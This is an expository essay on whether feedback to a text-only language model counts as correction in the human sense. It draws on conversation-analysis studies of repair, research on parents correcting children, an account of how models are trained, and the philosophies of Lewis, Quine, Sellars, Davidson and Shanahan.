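# Can a text-only language model be corrected the way a human speaker is?

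## What correction involves, and what a text-only model is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its makers first train it on a very large collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A text-only language model takes in and produces only text, both in training and in use.

People constantly correct text-only language models. A user types "no, that's wrong", or a paid rater marks one answer as worse than another. But the word "correction" comes from dealings between people, who can usually look at the thing they disagree about or ask someone who has looked, and a text-only model cannot look. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether feedback on its factual claims is correction in the same sense, or only changes which words the model produces.

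### A correction between two people

"There's milk in the fridge" and "Burundi is south of Rwanda" are each typical of many other claims. Anyone in the kitchen can settle the first by opening the fridge. A traveller with a compass could check the second at the countries' shared border in East Africa, but hardly anyone does. Most people who know which country is further south learned it from a map, a teacher or a website.

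Suppose Alice, in the living room, claims that there's milk in the fridge. Bob had cereal an hour ago and doubts it, so he challenges her. One of them looks and finds no milk. Alice concedes that she must have finished the carton last night. She now believes there's no milk, so she adds it to the shopping list and gives up the idea of pancakes. A challenge becomes a correction only if the check supports it. If there had been a carton behind the juice, Bob would have been the one corrected.

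The Burundi example comes from *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then puts the same question to a program built on a language model. Both answer "Burundi", and Shanahan asks whether both of them know it. If Bob answered "Uganda" instead, the same steps would follow as in the kitchen, except that he and Alice would check a map on a phone. Neither of them sees Burundi, so they rely on the testimony of surveyors and mapmakers they have never met. Testimony here means what someone else says, taken as a reason to believe it. According to Shanahan, people can find out whether a sentence is true by looking for themselves, consulting a book or a website, asking someone knowledgeable, thinking the matter through or arguing it out. He holds that all of these depend on agreed criteria outside the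 speaker, against which others can assess what the speaker says.

### How people repair their talk

The kitchen scene is tidier than real conversation. In the 1970s Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, three founders of conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), went through a large collection of taped everyday conversations to see what people do when something goes wrong. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) soon replaces the term "correction" with "repair", for two reasons. Much repair replaces nothing, as when a speaker pauses to search for a name. Repair also does not always coincide with error. One speaker changed "the bell" to "the doorbell", though "bell" was not wrong, while obvious slips often passed without remark.

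Their main finding is that speakers mostly fix problems in their own speech, usually before the turn is over. Listeners wait until the speaker has finished, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance to fix the problem. When listeners do step in, they usually point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. On one tape, somebody says that it's about three o'clock. The listener asks what time it is, hears "three" again, and remarks that it seemed earlier. The speaker then looks or thinks again, says that it's two, which the listener had not suggested, and apologises.

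People do sometimes supply a correction for another speaker, but they usually soften it. Ben tells his friends to listen to the pigeons, and Bill suggests "quail", adding "I think". Ben seems to consider this, is silent for a second and a half, and then says it's a pigeon. Both men can hear the birds, and the attempted correction fails on that evidence. Schegloff and colleagues add that people tend to hear a flat correction as disagreement. They give no counts, so their claim that self-correction is "vastly more common" rests on their reading of the tapes. By "preference" they mean the way turns at talk are organised, and they make no claim about what anybody wants.

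Almost forty years later, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues counted how often listeners signal trouble in conversation. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), they filmed relaxed talk among family and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Lao, Siwu, Russian and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours, or one every 1.4 minutes. Three kinds of signal made up 92% of the cases on average. A listener can leave the trouble unspecified ("Huh?"), ask about one part of what was said ("Who?"), or propose an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?").

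People in all 12 languages chose among these signals in much the same way, using the most specific one they could. A listener who asks "Who?", for example, tells the speaker that everything except the name got through, so the speaker only has to clarify the name. With no noise, overlap or distraction, the estimated chance of a bare "Huh?" or its equivalent was 39%. Noise during the turn that caused the problem raised it to 78%. When a first "Huh?" didn't clear things up, the chance that the next signal was equally vague fell to about 17%.

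All this concerns trouble in hearing and understanding, so the figure of 1.4 minutes doesn't measure how often people contradict each other about facts. It bears on factual correction indirectly, because Bob cannot tell whether Alice is wrong until he knows what she said and meant, and people evidently have a fast, shared routine for establishing that first.

### Correcting children

Schegloff and colleagues noticed that parents seemed to correct small children rather freely, an apparent exception to the rule that people avoid correcting others. The researchers made this observation in passing, based on only a little taped material, and suggested that such correction is a temporary device for people who cannot yet monitor themselves. Psychologists have since studied it more closely because it bears on how people learn language.

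Early evidence suggested that parents treat children's errors of grammar and errors of fact differently. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents' explicit approval or disapproval did not depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical. Parents seemed to respond to its meaning, as Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman recount in *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (1984). A child could apparently get the grammar wrong and still hear "that's right" if the claim was true.

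Besides giving explicit approval, adults can correct a child by saying back, in the conventional form, what the child seems to have meant. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults reformulated mistakes significantly more often than they repeated correct sentences. They did so at similar rates for errors of sound, word form, word choice and sentence structure, and more often with younger children, who made more mistakes. Because the meaning stays the same while the words differ, the child can infer that the words were the problem.

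The children paid attention to the corrections. Some repeated the corrected element in their next turn, or acknowledged it with a "yeah". They also rejected a reformulation when the adult had misunderstood them, which shows that they were comparing the adult's version with what they had meant. But these were only five children, and a child's next turn is weak evidence of what the child will say a month later. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024), a paper about teaching small language models through demonstrations, notes that corrective feedback helps people learning a second language, but that researchers dispute how available and effective it is for children learning their first.

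For facts there is a smaller body of evidence, and it bears more directly on the milk and the map. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, coded 166 transcripts of mothers talking at home with children aged two to six. They took the first ten questions the mother asked in each. Children gave relevant answers to 732 of them. Mothers let 506 of those answers pass without comment and followed up 226, more often with approval than with anything else. The coders could establish the truth for 84 of the answers that got a follow-up, and the mothers' responses differed sharply:

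| Child's answer | Number | Mother approved | Mother said it was wrong | Mother asked again, neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Incorrect | 20 | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Twenty wrong answers make a thin sample, but the pattern has an interesting consequence. A mother who simply repeats her question has given the child no new information about the world. She has still given a hint, because she is likelier to repeat it when the answer was wrong. The strength of the hint follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

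P(wrong | asked again) / P(right | asked again) = [P(asked again | wrong) / P(asked again | right)] × [P(wrong) / P(right)]

The first fraction in square brackets is 0.35 / 0.08, a little over 4. If the child was guessing between two equally likely answers, then after being asked again, the child should think the guess is more than four times as likely to be wrong as right. In the transcripts, where most answers were right to begin with, the odds are much closer to even, with seven repeated questions following wrong answers and five following right ones.

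The inference makes sense only if the person asking knows the answer, and Bonawitz and colleagues tested whether four- and five-year-olds understand this. An experimenter hid a sticker under one of two cups, let the child guess, and then asked whether that was the child's final guess. She had first looked under the cups for half of the children, and she told the other half that she hadn't looked and didn't know. When she knew, 14 of 22 children switched cups, compared with 7 of 22 when she didn't. A second experiment left out a warm-up in which the children had watched her respond to another person's answers, and there 12 of 18 switched when she knew and 6 of 18 when she didn't. The groups were small, and about a third of the children switched even when the experimenter knew no more than they did. Overall, though, the children gave more weight to a doubt from someone who had looked.

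### Five conditions of correction

The cases of the fridge, the map, the tapes and the cups suggest that a full correction between speakers involves five things. The list combines points from those cases, and no single author above proposes it.

Correction requires *an independent standard*, something that determines whether a claim is true regardless of what the speakers say. If Alice and Bob agree that there's milk but the shelf is bare, both are wrong. Without such a standard, one person can get another to agree but can't correct them. The standard depends on the claim. Shanahan contrasts the first person to walk on the Moon with the place Frodo Baggins returned to after the ring was destroyed. Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, while Frodo's return is a fact about an imaginary one, which readers check in the novel because nobody can get closer to it than the text. Claims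 about milk and Burundi are harder for a text-only model because their truth depends on the physical world.

Somebody also needs *access* to the standard. Alice can get it by looking for herself or through someone she has reason to trust. The person making the correction needs access because otherwise there is no reason to accept the objection, as the children with the cups partly understood. It also helps the person being corrected, who can then check the objection instead of just giving in. Access through other people is common. Almost everyone knows about Burundi this way, and nobody concludes that people can't be corrected about African geography. However, these people can look at many other things for themselves.

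Suppose that Bob opens the fridge and finds a carton of oat drink. Alice may be wrong about what is in the fridge, or she may use "milk" for oat drink as well. If she does use the word that way, telling her to look again won't help, because she will see the carton and stand by what she said. She and Bob need a *diagnosis* of whether the fault lies in the fact or in the word. If she was wrong about the fact, she should change her mind about the fridge, but if the word was at fault, she can keep her belief and change how she reports it. Similarly, somebody who pictures the map of East Africa correctly but has the names of two countries swapped can keep the picture and change the names. Listeners do much of this diagnosis through the quick questions they ask every minute or two, and children did it too when they turned down a reformulation that missed their meaning.

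Conceding a point is easy, but a correction takes hold only when there is *uptake*, a change that spreads as far as it should and lasts. A person who accepts that Burundi is south of Rwanda should also accept that Rwanda is north of Burundi, and that driving south from Kigali, the Rwandan capital, leads to the Burundian border. The change shouldn't affect unrelated beliefs, such as where Kenya is. And it should still be there next week, when somebody else asks in different words.

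The fifth condition is *answerability*. Once Alice has told Bob that there was milk, he can ask her why she said so. She can give her grounds, take the claim back or apologise, as the speaker who was an hour out about the time did. If she is often wrong, Bob will stop taking her word for what's in the fridge. Dingemanse and colleagues describe people in conversation as committing themselves jointly to what they are doing and becoming "morally accountable" for its success. A kitchen thermometer is not answerable in this way. It can read three degrees too high by an independent standard, and a cook with a better thermometer can adjust it so that it reads correctly from then on, but nobody expects it to take back its earlier readings.

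As the thermometer example shows, something can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others, and people are often corrected without meeting all five. A tourist who asks the way, hears "no, the station is behind you" and turns round hasn't checked the claim and won't be accountable to anyone. A text-only model may therefore meet some of the conditions, have a workable substitute for others and lack the rest. Working out which requires knowing what happens inside the model when someone tells it that it is wrong.

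### How a text-only model works

The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact description. A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number attached. These numbers are the weights. The model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It turns each token into a string of numbers and passes these through many layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so that the numbers for "it" in a sentence about a student and an easy class come to reflect that "it" means the class. At the end comes a probability for every token on the list:

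P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1))

A text-only language model is a program that calculates the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To write a sentence, it picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text.

Training sets the weights. The program takes a passage somebody wrote, predicts each token from those before it, and compares the prediction with the token that follows. A number called the loss measures how bad the prediction was. The standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

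Given the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", an imaginary half-trained model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Burundi", 0.15 to "Tanzania", 0.15 to "Uganda" and 0.10 to everything else together. (For simplicity, each country's name is a single token here.) If the passage continues with "Burundi", the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If it continues with "Uganda", the loss is −ln 0.15, or about 1.90. The training program then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the usual design, the model gives each token a score and then converts the scores to probabilities. Training pushes the actual next token's score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. When the next token is "Burundi", these amounts are 0.40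 up for "Burundi" and 0.15 down for each of "Tanzania" and "Uganda". If this raises the probability of "Burundi" to 0.70, the loss on that passage drops to 0.36. Training repeats this step across a collection that often runs to trillions of words.

Training looks much like correction in that the model makes a prediction, the prediction is compared with something outside the model, and the model changes in a lasting way. But the comparison is with the next word in a document. Suppose that 100 documents contain the sentence, and that 90 continue with "Burundi" and 10, mistakenly, with "Uganda". A model that gives the two names probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 has an average loss of about 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is more accurate about the geography but has an average loss of about 0.47. Training would move the second model towards the first, because the loss measures how well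 a model predicts what people wrote, whether or not they were right. The example is artificial, since real documents also differ in the text before the sentence, and a model can pick up on signs that a passage is careless. It therefore doesn't predict how often a real model will say "Uganda".

This stage produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "highly capable but hardly useful". It continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into something people can talk to. Developers train it further on sample questions with good answers, and then on people's rankings of its responses, though raters can prefer a false response to a true one. Post-training changes the weights again, so it can in principle also correct a mistake about Rwanda.

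Shanahan argued, in the months around the release of ChatGPT, that because a language model "just models what words are likely to follow", its inner workings cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, and that post-training only skews the distribution towards words that raters approve of. Millière and Buckner call this kind of reasoning the redescription fallacy. The goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, and a network that has to predict text about chess or arithmetic may develop ways of working out chess or arithmetic. Finding out what a trained model can do therefore requires experiments, including interventions on its internal states.

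Their argument seems the stronger one in that exchange. But their objection doesn't answer another of Shanahan's arguments, which is that a text-only model, whatever it represents internally, can't check its words against anything outside text. A model might represent the map of Africa very accurately and still be unable to detect that the map was wrong.

### Where feedback goes

Once training is over, a conversation does not change the weights. When a user writes that Burundi, not Uganda, is south of Rwanda, those words join the context, the text that the model has before it when it produces an answer. The next calculation uses a longer input and the same weights, so in the formula the correction changes what is to the right of the bar but not the function. The model's answer may well be "Burundi" for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts with a fresh context and the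 same weights as before. A person who is corrected about Rwanda has no such division between what she hears today and what she is like tomorrow. Feedback to a language model can change either the context or the weights, and a change to one need not affect the other.

The model is also distinct from the system around it. Shanahan points out that a bare model is not even a conversational partner. In a simple question-answering program, other software places hidden text before the user's question. This text describes a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable assistant, with a few sample questions and answers. The software then adds a label after the user's question to mark the assistant's turn, and the model continues the script. The surrounding software can also run a web search and paste the results into the context, or save a note for later conversations. Systems that consulted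 outside sources already existed when Shanahan wrote. So "it can look that up" may be true of the system but false of the model inside it. When Alice says that a chatbot checked the map, she is talking about the system.

Most leading models today take images as well as text, and many also take sound. Text-only models are now mainly smaller models whose weights anyone can download, specialised models for text or code, and models that researchers train from scratch on a chosen body of writing to see what can be learned from it. A model trained on photographs is not text-only, even if a particular user only types to it. Strictly text-only models are still worth studying because they isolate the effect of learning words without encountering the things they refer to. Such a model has been trained on countless sentences containing the word "milk" but has never encountered milk, and some philosophers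 hold that without such encounters there is nothing for a correction to be about.

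## How conventions tie words to experience

The sound of "milk" has no natural connection to the white liquid from cows, which French speakers call "lait". When Bob tells Alice that she's wrong about the milk, he relies on a connection between the word and the liquid that neither of them invented. The twentieth-century American philosophers David Lewis, W. V. O. Quine, Wilfrid Sellars and Donald Davidson tried to explain how speakers maintain this connection. They disagree about where experience plays a role, so what a text-only model lacks depends on the account.

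### Lewis: truthfulness and trust

In a paper for Gunderson's collection *Language, Mind, and Knowledge* (1975), Lewis starts by treating a language as a mathematical function that pairs each sentence with the conditions under which it is true. One such function, L, pairs "There's milk in the fridge" with every situation in which the fridge contains cow's milk. Another, L*, pairs it with every situation in which the fridge contains cow's milk or oat drink. Neither function is more correct, and Lewis asks what makes one of them the language that a particular group speaks.

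His answer is that the group has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the terms, people are truthful in L if they utter a sentence only when they believe that what it means in L holds. They are trusting in L if they believe what the sentences they hear mean in L. Lewis's own wording, which *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes, is slightly different: a truthful speaker tries never to utter a sentence that is untrue in the language. Truthfulness and trust in L are a convention when six conditions hold, with room for a few exceptions:

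1. Everyone in the group is truthful and trusting in L.
2. Everyone believes that the others are.
3. This belief gives each person a reason to be truthful and trusting in L too.
4. People prefer that everyone conform, rather than everyone but one.
5. Some alternative, such as truthfulness and trust in L*, would have worked as well if people had generally kept to it.
6. All this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

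Suppose Bob phones from the shop to ask whether they need anything. Alice has only oat drink in the fridge, and she knows that Bob, like everybody else they know, uses "milk" for cow's milk. If she tells him there's milk, he'll come home without any. If everybody used "milk" for both drinks, the same sentence would be true and Bob would understand it correctly. The convention is arbitrary, but Alice has a good reason to follow it because Bob does.

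The account also gives a separate standard for each fault Bob might find with Alice when he opens the fridge and sees oat drink. Her belief is false if it doesn't match what is in the fridge, and she is out of step in speaking L* if other speakers don't speak it.

A text-only model produces sentences that mostly fit L because it learned from text whose writers mostly kept to the convention, but that isn't enough to make it a party to the convention. Lewis's speakers keep to L because of what they believe about one another. Beliefs also tie their sentences to experience. Alice looks, forms a belief about the fridge, and chooses a sentence that L pairs with that belief. A model without beliefs would produce text that fits L without taking part in the convention. But Lewis can't show that the model has no beliefs, because he assumes belief and uses it to explain language.

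### Quine: sentences at the edge

Quine's account explains how looking into a fridge should change what Alice believes, which Lewis's does not. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine pictures everything people accept, from everyday facts of geography to logic, as a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges. A conflict with experience at the edge forces changes further in, but experience doesn't determine which changes.

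Quine later called the sentences at the edge observation sentences. In a definition that Murphy (2015) quotes, an observation sentence is one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation at the time. "It's raining" is a good example, but "It rained on Tuesday" isn't, because people's verdicts on it depend on what they remember. Quine concedes that even "It's raining" requires stored information, since people must have learned the words to judge it. He means to exclude information that some speakers have and others lack.

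By this test, "There's milk in the fridge" lies slightly in from the edge. With the door open, everyone will agree to "There's a white carton", but they may disagree over "That's milk" if Alice remembers pouring oat drink into an old milk carton. One problem with the definition is that Alice and Bob never receive quite the same stimulation, because they have different eyes and stand in different places. According to *Quine, evidence, and our science*, Quine's definition doesn't support his own view of language as a "social art" and makes the sharing of evidence seem like an afterthought. The article proposes a fix that keeps the rest of his approach.

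The messier part of the account is what happens when an observation goes against expectations. Alice expects to see a carton because she accepts several things at once:

- A: she put a carton in the fridge last night.
- B: nobody has taken it out since.
- C: cartons don't vanish on their own.
- D: her eyes are working and the fridge light is on.

If all four are true, she will see a carton (S). She sees none. Logic allows her this much:

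(A and B and C and D) → S; not S; therefore not (A and B and C and D)

At least one of the four is false, but she can't tell which from the empty shelf alone. In Quine's phrase, her statements face experience "only as a corporate body". She could even keep all of A, B and C by deciding that she is hallucinating. In practice she'll give up B, or perhaps A, because people tend to change their other beliefs as little as possible. Quine's example is the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Some experiences would lead almost anyone to revise that statement and a few related ones, but leave physics alone. For Quine, a statement is near the edge only in the sense that people are relatively likely to revise it when experience conflicts with what they believe.

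This causes trouble for diagnosis, the step in which Alice and Bob work out whether she was wrong about the fridge or about the word. Quine observes that "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also false if "killed" had meant "begat". But he thinks it makes no sense to divide the truth of a single sentence into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from the world. If Quine is right, Bob can't find out what Alice means by "milk" by studying only the sentence she got wrong. He can still diagnose her mistake, but he has to draw on much more of her language, for example by asking whether she'd put oat drink on a list of dairy products or warn a guest with a milk allergy about it.

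A text-only model can also answer those further questions. Its answers draw on how sentences bear on one another, and a user can learn a lot about how it uses "milk" by asking. But no sight, smell or taste of milk leads it to accept or give up a sentence about milk.

### Sellars: getting into language and out again

Speakers can't become competent by learning only how sentences relate to other sentences. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, lists three kinds of behaviour that are essential to any language. When Alice opens the fridge and says "There's no milk", she makes what Sellars calls a language entry transition, which starts from something that isn't language. When she adds "so we can't make pancakes", she makes a move within language. When she then says "I'll go and get some" and puts on her coat, she makes a language departure transition, from words to action.

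Alice doesn't choose to see that there's no milk. Sellars points out that a person can decide to look in the next room but can't decide to take there to be a burglar in it. Likewise, Alice can choose whether to open the fridge, but once she has opened it in good light, she can't choose what she is ready to say. Looking can correct her partly because her wish to have been right about the milk has little effect on the result.

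Sellars also explains how people learn to respond correctly without already knowing the rules. A toddler's parents know that people ought to say "milk" in front of milk, so they encourage the child when the word fits and discourage it when it doesn't. The child comes to conform to the pattern without grasping any rule. Sellars compares this with the dance of honeybees, which natural selection shaped without any bee having the pattern in mind, although the child's parents do have the pattern in mind when they train the child. At first the child makes noises that only sound like words. They count as words once the child has a practical grasp of how they function, and later the child can criticise other people's speech and its own.

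Sellars thinks that the combinations speakers avoid play by far the more important role in tying words to experience. For example, someone who says "It's raining and it's not raining" when the listener needs a real answer isn't saying anything about the weather, even if they pronounce the words correctly.

A text-only model has much of the behaviour that Sellars puts within language. It goes from "no milk" to "no pancakes" and seldom combines sentences that flatly contradict each other. It learned these patterns in training without first having to grasp a rule, which is also how children start on Sellars's account. But it has no transition from seeing milk to saying "milk", or from saying "I'll get some" to going to the shop.

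A text-only model may still have some entry and departure transitions. Sellars notes that speakers learn to respond to pieces of language as well as to tables and pennies. They can look at an inscription and classify it as "2 + 2 = 4", and they can go from "I will say '2 + 2 = 4'" to saying it. A text-only model receives and produces inscriptions. If somebody pastes in a shopping list, the model can report that "milk" is the third item, which looks much more like an entry transition than anything it says about the contents of a fridge.

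Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, complains that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves and transitions are and gives no basis for evaluating them. He adds that Sellars models thought on speech that a person directs at nobody else, and so neglects how people use language to cooperate. This is a serious gap for the question of correction, because although Sellars describes how parents train a child, other people play no role in his account of a competent speaker.

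### Davidson: two speakers and a cause

Davidson thinks a speaker needs someone else, such as Bob, for his words to be about anything. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (Montminy 2003) illustrates this view with a Robinson Crusoe who has spent his whole life alone but happens to make the same sounds as an English speaker. Robinson sometimes says "banana" in front of a banana. The causes include the banana, the light that bounced off it and the pattern of that light on his eyes. According to Davidson, nothing about Robinson on his own determines which of these he is responding to, so his word isn't about anything.

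Davidson thinks a second person makes it possible to settle what a word is about. Suppose Alice says "milk" with a carton in front of her and Bob. Alice must respond to cartons of milk as alike, Bob must do the same, and Bob must also find Alice's responses to them alike. The light reaching each person's eyes causes only that person's response, but the carton causes both responses, so Davidson concludes that the word is about the carton. He calls this arrangement triangulation, with one line from each person to the carton and a third from Bob to Alice, because he notices what she does.

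His second argument for triangulation concerns error, and it bears more directly on correction. Davidson holds that to believe something, a creature must understand that the belief could be false, which requires the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. He argues that it can get that idea only by communicating with others in language, because a creature that has never compared its responses with another's can't distinguish how things seem from how they are. When Alice says "milk" and Bob, looking at the same carton, says "oat drink", at least one of them must be wrong if they mean the same by "milk". Disagreements like this over a shared object give people the idea of a mistake. On Davidson's view, then, people can't have beliefs before they take part in exchanges in which others can correct them.

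Unlike Lewis, Davidson doesn't need Alice and Bob to share a convention. As Gauker describes Davidson's method, an interpreter works out what a speaker's sentences mean by noting the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right. The interpreter can conclude that "Es regnet" means that it's raining because German speakers generally hold it true when it rains nearby. Similarly, Bob can notice that Alice keeps saying "milk" in front of oat drink and conclude that she means something wider by the word than he does. Gauker thinks Davidson is mistaken to treat shared languages as inessential. But in the milk case, both Lewis's and Davidson's approaches require Bob to have some way to observe what Alice is talking about.

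### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan draws on the same tradition when he denies that a language model has beliefs. People, he writes, can "triangulate" on objective reality by consulting the world to settle their disagreements, and a language model by itself is not the sort of thing that can do this. Written out in steps, with the consequence for correction added at the end, the argument runs as follows:

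1. A system has beliefs about the world that people share only if it can update them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A bare language model has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words, and no means of applying any other outside criterion of truth, such as agreement with other speakers.
3. Without such access or such a criterion, a system can't update beliefs in the light of evidence from the world.
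4. So a bare language model has no beliefs about the world.
5. So when someone tells it that it's wrong about the milk, there is no belief to correct.

Shanahan states premises 1 and 2 almost in these words. He leaves premise 3 unstated, and step 5 goes beyond his argument, since correction isn't his topic. He allows that some system built on a language model could deserve to be described as having beliefs, and he discusses tools, images and robots as ways towards such a system. He asks whether people would still want to use the word "belief" once they knew more about how the system works, and doesn't claim that there is a deep fact about what belief "really" is.

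To support the conclusion, he argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares this to knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, which can't be the same as knowing a fact, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state one.

Quine helps most with premise 1, the link between belief and updating. In his picture, people have to keep the edge of their system of beliefs consistent with experience, which makes the whole system a view of the world and not just a set of sentences. He also explains why Shanahan was right not to require a separate test of every belief. Shanahan's requirement concerns what a system needs to have any beliefs at all, so Alice can have beliefs about Burundi without going there.

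Sellars supports the claim in premise 2 that the model has no access to an external reality, because it lacks any transition from milk to a sentence about milk. Lewis supports the claim that the model can't use agreement with other speakers as a criterion, because agreement in his sense requires people to expect things of one another and act on those expectations, not just to say what others say. Davidson supports both premises and gives a reason for premise 3, since he thinks a creature gets the idea of being wrong only by comparing its responses to the world with somebody else's. Shanahan mentions Davidson's argument in a note but says his own point is different, because Davidson was asking whether a creature without language can have beliefs, and a language model produces plenty of language.

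None of the four accounts supports premise 2 in the broad form that Shanahan gives it. The model has access to the text that a user types, and that text comes from outside the model. If the model reports that a pasted shopping list doesn't include milk and the user objects, the list is still in the context. User and model are responding to the same text, which determines who is right, and the model can take it into account in its next answer. On Sellars's account this may even be an entry transition. So premise 2 should be narrower: a bare text-only model has no access to the fridge except through what people write about it. With that premise, the argument is still a strong one against the model having beliefs about the milk in the fridge, but it gives no reason to deny that the model has beliefs about the text in front of it.

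### Does a thinker need company?

Montminy rejects Davidson's claim that a creature must actually have triangulated with somebody to think. At most, he argues, it must be capable of doing so. If Robinson looks at a banana and says "banana" the day before he meets his companion Friday, and does exactly the same afterwards, Davidson has to say that only the later remark is about a banana. But meeting Friday isn't supposed to have taught Robinson where to direct his attention, so it's hard to see why it should make that difference. Montminy compares truth with colour. Even if being red is a matter of how normal observers would judge a surface, a surface can be red without anybody having looked at it.

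He also thinks Robinson can get the idea of error by himself, and describes three ways. A stick half under water looks bent, but from another angle it looks straight, so at least one impression was wrong. Every stone Robinson throws into the pond sinks, until one day the pond is frozen and the stone bounces. And when a distant horse seems to have three legs, Robinson can imagine how it would look from somewhere else.

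If Montminy is right, premise 2 loses some of its force, because a system might not need agreement with other speakers. Shanahan's defenders can accept that, because all three of Robinson's ways of discovering a mistake still depend on access to things other than words. He is alone, but he can see a stick, a pond and a horse. Montminy even suggests replacing Davidson's demanding condition on belief with a more plausible one that is very close to premise 1: a creature must be disposed to adjust its representations appropriately when its environment changes.

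The closest a text-only model comes to the frozen pond is in training, when it predicted one word and the document continued with another. But its prediction was checked against a document, which may itself have been mistaken, rather than against a physical thing like the ice that Robinson's stone bounced off.

Another of Montminy's arguments poses more of a problem for Shanahan's side. He says that even with Friday present, "banana" could refer to stimulations that come from bananas rather than to bananas. He defines these stimulations so that there is one if and only if there is a banana. A banana behind a wall still counts, because it is disposed to produce them. If we reinterpret other words to match, so that "ripe" means "stimulation that comes from a ripe thing", every sentence stays true in the same circumstances. Montminy concludes that this sort of ambiguity affects everybody and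 doesn't prevent anyone from thinking. A critic of Shanahan might therefore say that it is harmless if a model's "milk" is ambiguous between milk and writing about milk.

The two ambiguities differ, however, in whether the choice of reading affects a sentence's truth. Montminy's stimulations occur whenever there are bananas and never otherwise, so a sentence about one is true exactly when the same sentence about the other is. But people write "there's milk in the fridge" when there is none, and nobody writes about most cartons of milk. If a model's sentences were about what people tend to write, an empty fridge wouldn't show that any of them was wrong, so we can correct the model about milk only on a reading that allows it to be wrong about milk. Montminy makes a similar point about a cruder theory, on which Robinson would always be right because "banana" refers to whatever stimulations prompt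 him to say it.

### Are moves within language enough?

Sellars held that language needs entry and departure transitions as well as inferences. Some of his successors, hyper-inferentialists such as the philosopher Ryan Simonelli, hold instead that the moves within language suffice for meaning. On this view, the meaning of "milk" depends on what sentences containing the word imply, what implies them and what they rule out. For example, if something is milk, it came from a mammal, it will spoil, and it isn't suitable for a vegan. So a speaker who handles all such connections correctly knows what "milk" means, even without having seen any.

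Hyper-inferentialism is more plausible than it may sound. Many people use "mortgage" or "prime number" competently without being able to pick one out by sight, and a person who has always been blind can learn that scarlet is a kind of red and that nothing is red and green all over. Sellars's emphasis on the combinations that speakers avoid also helps its case, since a model can learn these from text. If hyper-inferentialism is right, never having encountered milk doesn't by itself prevent a text-only model from using "milk" meaningfully.

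That doesn't refute Shanahan, because his argument is about belief and he takes no position on meaning. Inferences from one sentence to another don't settle which sentences to believe. Alice can reason "there's milk, so we can have pancakes" or "there's no milk, so I'll go to the shop". Both inferences are good, and a speaker who knows what "milk" means can follow either. Which one Alice should use depends on whether there is milk in the fridge. A hyper-inferentialist could reply that another person's report can also settle this, and that reports come in words. This is a better reply than one that appeals to meaning alone, but it relies on someone having looked in the fridge.

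### What the training objective leaves open

Millière and Buckner warn against judging a system by its training objective alone, which counts against Shanahan's claim that a model's inner workings can't be sensitive to truth. A story might have Alice put a carton of milk in the fridge, Bob finish it overnight and Alice come down to make pancakes. Keeping track of whether any milk is left helps to predict how the story continues, so training might produce a mechanism that does this. We can't tell whether a model has such a mechanism just from the fact that it predicts the next word.

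Shanahan's defenders can give up that claim and keep the numbered argument, which doesn't mention the training objective. Premise 2 is about what information reaches the model. Whatever its internal mechanisms, the model gets no information about the carton in Alice's fridge tonight until somebody types it in.

But people do type such things, and this makes premise 3 the most doubtful step in the argument. Suppose Alice writes that she has just looked and there's no milk. Her message is evidence about the fridge, and a model may respond by changing its answer and everything that depended on it. Bob, on the phone in the shop, also has only Alice's words, and nobody doubts that he can update his beliefs. His response is appropriate partly because he treats her differently from somebody who is guessing, as the children with the cups began to do. Whether a model also does this is a question about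 its abilities, so if Millière and Buckner are right, only experiments can answer it.

Shanahan would point out that Bob, unlike the model, has opened plenty of fridges. He grants that the model's words are connected to things, but only "indirectly and parasitically", through the people who wrote its training text. But many of Bob's words are also connected to things indirectly. He has never seen Burundi and may not be able to tell an elm from a beech, yet he can talk about all three and be wrong about them.

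## Speakers who cannot check for themselves

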